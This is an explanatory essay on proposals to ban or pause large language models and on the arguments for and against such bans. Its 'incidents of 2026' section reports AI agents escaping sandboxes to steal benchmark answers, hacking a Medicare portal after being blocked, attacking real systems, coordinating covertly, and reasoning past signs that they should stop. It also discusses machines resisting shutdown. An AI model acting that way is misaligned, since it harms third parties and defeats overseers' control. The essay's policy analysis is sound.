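# Should large language models be banned? The arguments, and what happened when earlier technologies were restricted

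## What would it mean to ban large language models, and what has been proposed?

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have called for developers to stop building these models, or the stronger systems that may follow them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim in the British House of Commons that month. Neither bill would outlaw language models as such. People use the word "ban" for several quite different measures, and many claims made for or against a ban are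 true of only some of them.

### Training, release and use

A language model starts as a network of billions of random numbers, called parameters. During training, the network receives text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for each token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions become very good. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper or a half-written program well requires some grasp of chemistry or programming, which is why one model can translate, answer questions and write code. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, and lately into an agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps by running code,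 browsing the web and operating other software.

Training a leading model takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. Companies release trained models in two main ways. A company can keep the parameters on its own machines and sell access, which lets it withdraw the model whenever it likes. Or it can publish the parameters, making an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can copy and run, and that nobody can withdraw. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, whereas hundreds of millions of people use language models. Regulators would therefore have far fewer people to monitor under a law aimed at training than under one aimed at use.

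Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes (FLOP, for floating-point operations). A rule of thumb for an ordinary language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. For each parameter and token, two operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training run therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

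A limit on compute appeals to legislators because a developer knows how much compute a model will use before anyone can test what the model can do. But compute is a weak indicator of ability. As methods improve, which researchers call algorithmic progress, later models need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed limit allows stronger models every year.

### Five measures under one name

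The bluntest kind of ban would make it illegal to run or consult a language model. It would affect the most people and end the benefits immediately, and enforcing it against open-weight models would mean policing private computers. None of the proposals of September 2026 would ban the use of existing chatbots.

A ban on release lets a company build any model it likes, provided it keeps the model in-house, either permanently or until a regulator approves its release. This protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but it does much less about accidents in the laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026, one of the incidents that prompted the bills.

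A cap on training forbids training runs above a certain size. Researchers have drafted an international agreement to impose such a cap, led by the United States and China. A legislature can also restrict the data centers that house the chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed this earlier in 2026 in a bill that Sanders's office presented in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

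A moratorium, or pause, stops work for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Its effect depends largely on how it ends. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI, asked supporters of a pause when they would ever know that it was safe to resume, and why the same caution would not apply forever. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he also asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years.

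Prohibiting only superintelligence would leave existing systems alone, which makes it sound like the mildest measure. Such a law also needs rules for the work that leads up to superintelligence, because nobody can examine a superintelligence until somebody has built one, and by then the prohibition has failed. Both of the September bills contain such rules, and in the first year these would mostly be what affects AI companies, rather than the prohibition itself.

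### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The demands began with an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. GPT-4 could stay on sale, and companies could keep releasing smaller models. Over a thousand people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

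The pause was meant to let safety research catch up. Aaronson admitted that the six-month figure baffled him until a colleague explained that they had signed because academics had barely written their papers on ChatGPT's safety when GPT-4 made them obsolete. That is a real problem, but a six-month pause would do little to solve it. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, and no government imposed one.

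Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In a TIME article the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted large clusters of chips shut down and a ceiling on training compute, lowered over the years to offset algorithmic progress. He said states should enforce these limits, if necessary by military strikes on data centres that broke them. The ban would last until researchers solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In Aaronson's reconstruction of the position, scaling could resume when people understood their AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems would do nothing bad. Aaronson did not share Yudkowsky's view but found it more coherent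 than that of signatories who had been ridiculing GPT's abilities until the week before.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which was about a sentence long. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bengio signed again, joined by his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

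In 2023 the signatories wanted to hold back the next model, whatever it turned out to be, while the 2025 statement targeted a kind of system that did not yet exist and left the next model alone. The second condition was also new, since it gave the public a say and could not be met by safety research alone. The prohibition is strictly speaking a moratorium, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it, but it has no end date and no test for either condition. The statement leaves open who would count the scientists and how large a majority makes a consensus, so a legislature that wanted to act on it would have to write those rules.

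### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, called it "forthcoming legislation". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that there was only a summary and no full text yet. By the time they unveiled the bill on 23 September, its central definition had changed.

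The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI system with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, referred to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The bill's text agrees with the press release. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

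The change matters because, under the earlier wording, a prosecutor in 2026 could plausibly have argued that the best models on the market already matched people across a broad range of tasks, and the ban would then have covered products in daily use. The words "exceeds" and "most" limit it to systems more capable than present ones, though perhaps not by much. Neither version specifies which humans count, and a model may beat the average adult at most tasks years before it beats the best expert at each. The alternative test, the ability to disempower humanity, does not depend on that comparison, but no one could establish it by experiment.

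Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause the development of "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Meta used nearly four times that much compute for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so during the pause no American company could lawfully develop a new model on a scale that the industry had reached two years earlier. Another bill before the U.S. Congress sets its threshold for an advanced system ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the sponsors chose the lower figure rather than adopting a customary one.

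The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. This is a firmer answer to Aaronson's question than the one in the 2025 statement, since anyone can check whether a department has staff and rules. But an administration hostile to the department could prolong the pause by failing to staff it.

Afterwards, a permit system would require any company building or selling advanced AI to have a federal charter and to get federal approval before releasing a model. The company would also have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and premises, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Casar told reporters that the bill forbids what he called "AI building AI", the use of AI systems to develop their successors. It would also outlaw any model that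 can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, and any that deceives people or tries to escape human control. These prohibitions depend on what a model does, and would apply however little compute was used to build it. A strict regulator might find the ban on deception awkward to apply, since testers have repeatedly caught commercial models misleading people in experiments.

Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business. The government could also seize and destroy the company's technology. The bill would commit the United States to seek international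 agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence anywhere.

Casar did not want voters to see the proposal as an attack on the products they use. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," he said at the unveiling. Under the reported terms, he was probably right about the existing service. But the pause covers development, so a company could not train a large successor until the department opened.

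The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona promptly called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026) noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth" of the technology, could still veto them if they pass.

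### The Sobel bill

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs without government office a few minutes to argue for a proposed law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill and published it the day before, as MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its capacity to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Unlike the American bill, it makes no comparison with human intelligence.

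This definition would allow a machine that outdid every living mathematician, provided it posed no threat to the state, but would forbid a much narrower system that could disable the police. Security services are used to assessing threats to the state, so they could apply this test more easily than one that asks whether a machine is cleverer than people. But a court might still have to judge what a system could do before it had done anything.

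Most of the draft deals with what ControlAI calls precursors. Computing capacity is a "precursor resource". Large suppliers would have to keep a register of who receives it, how much and for what purpose, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence. "Precursor skills" are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. A "precursor accelerant" is an objective that would make superintelligence much more feasible, and the draft names one, automating AI research.

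Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against any material improvement in the four skills, for instance by filtering training data and not rewarding the wrong behaviour. The rules would also have to cover other abilities that carry over into those skills, such as programming, since a model that gets better at writing software generally gets better at finding vulnerabilities in it. The minister would have to show Parliament that the precautions went no further than the threat required, and review that reasoning at least every six months. Even so, it is hard to see how a company could train a markedly better general-purpose model in Britain without coming under these clauses. The draft treats work designed to improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, and neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code is a defence.

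The penalties are heavier than the American ones. An individual could receive a life sentence for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, or for intentionally pursuing the automation of AI research. The second offence covers AI systems that materially shape the direction or methods of research when no person has approved each main stage beforehand. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or a tenth of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would order the destruction of the models and other material involved. Ministers could also order a developer to stop an activity for renewable periods of up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule.

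The draft exempts activity that takes place wholly outside the United Kingdom, and companies train most frontier models in the United States and China. It would bind Google DeepMind's work in London, but a British user could still use a model trained in California. ControlAI would address this by requiring the government to seek a worldwide agreement and to convene ministers from other countries twice a year.

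More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September, asking him to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It also rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords for a "kill switch", a power to shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not prevent development or misuse elsewhere.

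A bill like Sobel's has almost no chance of becoming law without the government's help. Private members' bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time, as Pinsent Masons explained in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule come after the bills of MPs who have won a place in the annual ballot. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date of the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, and predicted that little would come of it. The debate seems not to have happened. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP, which could hardly have been the first if the Commons had already debated Sobel's bill.

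### Pacing

Between the two introductions, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei wanted this now because of early signs that AI was improving itself and because of the OpenAI incident of July. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had come too early, because the models of that time could not act in the world "in any coherent way".

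Amodei set out a three-step plan. Under one step, outside evaluators would examine frontier models with access comparable to that of a company's own employees. Within a day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do this too, The Indian Express reported, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction. Companies that agree among themselves to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, so Amodei also asked for antitrust waivers, which Altman saw no need to wait for.

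The reported plan would not make any system unlawful. It contains no compute threshold or prison sentence, and the companies would largely decide for themselves how much to slow down. Scripps News reported that Amodei told the UN Security Council on 23 September that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe. Critics focused on the companies' role. The investor David Sacks said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it, and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel. These criticisms conflict, because an agreement among the leading companies not to build something is the sort of arrangement that Gomez objects to. The waivers were meant to make such an agreement lawful.

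Sanders said at the launch of his bill that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Until when | Would today's chatbots survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | GPT-4 would have stayed; its stronger successors would have come later |
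| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Large training runs everywhere; large chip clusters would close | Until someone solves alignment | Probably not the big services, which run on large clusters |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; developing systems of 10²⁵ operations or more during the pause; later, releasing advanced models without federal approval | Ban: no end. Pause: until the new department has staff and rules | Probably, but without large new versions during the pause |
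| Sobel bill, September 2026 (ControlAI's draft) | Superintelligence; automating AI research; work designed to improve the listed dangerous skills | No end | Yes, barring an emergency order; stronger successors trained in Britain are doubtful |
| Amodei's pacing plan, September 2026 | Nothing by law | No set term | Yes, with slower improvement |

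## What is the case for a ban?

The campaigners behind the September bills argue mainly from the danger that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. As a set of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems more capable than people could escape human control.
2. Nobody knows how to give such systems reliable aims.
3. The first serious failure could be irreversible.
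4. Competition keeps any one company from stopping.
5. So only a prohibition will do.

The argument does not require an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. But to justify a ban, it must assume that licences, inspections or a slower pace would fail, which many people who share the worry about losing control do not accept.

### Could a capable system escape control?

Stuart Russell gave a well-known version of the worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). He considers a capable machine with a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. The machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off, so preventing shutdown becomes a useful step, even if nobody programmed it to survive. Acquiring money or computers becomes useful too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*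 (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with this argument. He thinks people seek dominance because they descend from social apes, not because they are intelligent, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. He also expects engineers to add objectives that serve as guardrails. Russell's argument does not rely on a drive for dominance, though, so LeCun's case depends mostly on engineers getting the guardrails right.

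The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a system's power to affect the world depends on the access people give it as well as on its intelligence, and that engineers already know how to restrict access, monitor behaviour and build in fail-safes. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone confers power, but it offers less assurance that companies will use the controls they have.

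### Can anyone give an AI reliable aims?

A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from parameters set by an automatic process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, points out that nobody can adjust those parameters by hand to give a system a particular goal. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different internal aims could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour in a new situation. Yudkowsky has long compared this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but still produced people who use contraception.

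Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, makes a similar case in the online magazine Persuasion and cites Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend their claim about alignment. They give general reasons to think success is far from guaranteed, and consider that enough to justify a halt.

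Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Developers can read and change every parameter of a model and rerun it as often as they like, which no one can do with an employee or a child. Belrose and Pope also expect a model trained on human writing to learn human values early. Russell, whose position is between the two, thinks engineers could make a machine safe by leaving it uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it. But companies have mostly not built their systems that way.

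### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, both sides were arguing about systems that nobody had built. MeriTalk reported that in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems, though nobody intended them to.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had switched off the usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service for downloading software packages. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Over about four days, they broke into its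 systems and took parts of three answer sets, which belonged to a different benchmark.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets its users download, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the immediate consequences limited, but thought similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. An OpenAI employee told Booth that OpenAI did not by default monitor models under evaluation.

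The Australian case did less damage but is harder to explain away, because nobody had asked this agent to hack anything. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal had blocked its requests, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). It read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information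 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not notify the responsible agency until 10 September, by an email that went unnoticed until the next day.

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases and found three, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get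 into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic judged at the time that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because its own prompts had misled the models.

In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence the model saw each time. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence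 in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

The same investigation offers some evidence that developers can fix the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far this result applies to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Reports of milder misbehaviour have continued. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reported in October that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a police department a tip about a homicide, in which it wrote that it recalled someone who matched a description.

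Many security specialists see ordinary negligence in these cases. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, faults OpenAI for letting every agent reach a shared component that had network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, add further barriers because they assume that attackers will eventually get through the first. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear power plants, told Booth that such plants often physically isolate critical systems from the internet. A Georgetown researcher told IT Brew that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy".

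They are right about how the models got out. Proper isolation would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented its own four incidents. Isolation would not have helped in Australia, where the agent needed the internet to do its research. Careless engineering also does not explain why several of the models continued after encountering signs that they should stop. The Hugging Face breach seems best described as both a "capability milestone" and a "process failure", as Andrew Philp of the security company TrendAI called it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack*.

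The incidents are therefore decent evidence that developers cannot yet make a model's aims reliable, but much weaker evidence that models will turn against people. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Horatau notes that OpenAI's agents did set up a covert channel to coordinate with one another, but they were still trying to pass a test.

### Would there be a second chance?

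Engineers have made bridges and aircraft safe partly by studying the ones that failed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can do this with superintelligence, because researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to take over, and the first system strong enough will be in a situation no test has reproduced. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and economic upheaval, but not a system able to disempower it permanently.

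In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a takeover would be irreversible. But he argued that researchers would not be unprepared, because weaker systems will fail in smaller ways first and people can learn from those failures. The incidents of 2026 look like the failures he had in mind, and both companies tightened their testing afterwards. But people can learn only from failures they notice, and Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. It says its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

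### Why not leave it to the companies?

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt writes that each AI company feels compelled to speed up because its competitors are doing the same. Some AI company leaders have more or less confirmed this. Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him.

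Companies do hold back individual products. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release in April because of the model's hacking ability. But no leading company has stopped trying to build a stronger model. Amodei's pacing plan assumes that companies that find it hard to slow down alone could do so together.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti replies that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. This is too strong, because extra time would reduce the danger if safety researchers used it well, which is why Anthropic supports pacing. Miotti argues more convincingly in *Persuasion* that even if a brilliant scientist solved the problem, another company or country could rush ahead without using the solution unless governments stopped it.

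A licensing authority might prevent that by making every developer adopt the solution. Scher and colleagues doubt that licensing could work yet, because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either, so inspectors would not know what to check for. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because they consider it uniquely dangerous.

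Russell signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence but described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a request only for adequate safety measures. Until somebody can say what measures would be adequate, requiring them would have much the same effect as a ban or moratorium.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. The most data comes from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023 and published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

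When Grace and colleagues asked a different random group about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI, the median was higher, at 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so at least some respondents were not reporting a settled estimate. The low response rate is another problem, though it is hard to say which way it would bias the result.

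The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method in 2022. It had specialists debate for months with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and offered prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasons. By the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. The debate barely narrowed the gap, and it ended before ChatGPT came out, so neither group had seen anything like the systems of 2026.

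Individual estimates are more recent but less representative. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%, a description that includes disasters short of extinction. People who run AI companies might have reason to exaggerate the power of their products or to play down a risk they are taking, so their estimates could be too high or too low.

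AI experts may also be unfamiliar with the argument. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the researchers' name for Russell's point that many different goals give a machine reason to avoid shutdown. All these figures are informed opinions about an event with no precedent, but they do show that a sizeable minority of the field takes extinction seriously and that the typical researcher thinks it unlikely.

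### Harms that have already happened

Other critics argue that language models are harming people now, and some of them distrust the extinction argument. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the open letter of March 2023 that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the people AI companies were already harming.

The most serious of these claims concern deaths. In February 2023 Scott Aaronson wrote that ChatGPT's death toll was zero. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. That November, families filed four more wrongful-death claims against the company. In December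 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her.

Other companies face similar claims. In 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google over a chatbot her son had confided in before his suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In March 2026, the father of a Florida man sued Google over its Gemini chatbot.

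Neither an allegation in a lawsuit nor a settlement establishes what caused a death. It is also hard to know how many people chatbots have helped through a crisis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and even a small helpful or harmful effect would matter a great deal.

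Language models have also made fraud cheaper. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent test phishing emails to 101 people. An AI system researched and wrote some of the emails by itself, and 54% of the people who received those clicked a link. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic spam. The experiment measured clicks rather than money stolen, but a criminal who can automate an expert's work can approach far more victims.

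The evidence on lost work is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies predate the much stronger models of late 2026, so neither rules out larger losses since.

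Authors and artists object that companies trained models on their work without asking or paying. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

These grievances are real, but the September bills are poorly suited to addressing them. A ban on superintelligence would not protect a teenager talking to an existing chatbot, and a pause in development might keep flawed models in use for longer. The harms are better arguments for product liability, protections for children and payment for training data. Someone who thought they justified a ban would need to support banning the use of language models, which neither bill does.

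### Did anyone agree to this?

A surgeon who thinks an operation has a one in ten chance of killing the patient needs the patient's consent, however much good the operation might do. Some AI developers give similar odds of a catastrophe that would affect everyone, but they don't have everyone's consent. Miotti recounts that when the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the developers of superintelligence think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Sanders relies on the same principle of consent when he says that the public, rather than a handful of technology companies, must decide. The argument holds even if the true risk is well below 10%, provided it is not negligible.

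Polls offer some support. In a March 2026 NBC News poll, a majority of registered US voters said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The Future of Life Institute asked a more direct question in an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

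Opponents reply that people can worry about AI without supporting a ban. The 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would accept it after proof of safety, and few respondents are likely to favor an unsafe product. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, so it had an interest in the result. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. That result is at least as consistent with pacing or licensing as with a prohibition. None of these surveys asked whether people would give up stronger models, and any medicines or tools that came with them, until the safety problem was solved.

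## What is the case against a ban?

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, people kept writing to Scott Aaronson to say that OpenAI was gambling with the future of humanity. Microsoft had just built a version of GPT into Bing, and the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, had declared its love to a New York Times reporter. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson explained why he still wanted language models to exist, at least for the time being. He was working at OpenAI, so he had an interest in the answer, but he set out most of the objections that people still raise. Some of these are still convincing, though others look quite different now, including to Aaronson.

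### What the models could teach people

Aaronson's main reason was curiosity. Humans had always been the only creatures on Earth that could hold an intelligent conversation. Now there was something else to talk to, and he wanted to see what he could learn from it. He expected much more from the science that a GPT-7 or GPT-8 might make possible.

Evidence of practical benefits was scarce in early 2023, but there is a fair amount now. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) followed 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two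 groups did not report significantly different outcomes, and OpenAI helped run the study.

Supporters of a ban can accept all this, because the benefits came from models that already exist, and a ban need not remove those. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that if developers stopped building stronger systems tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today, with most of the benefits still to come. Yudkowsky and Soares would even exempt medical AI, provided it had proper oversight and was not too general (*Can a technology really be stopped?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It).

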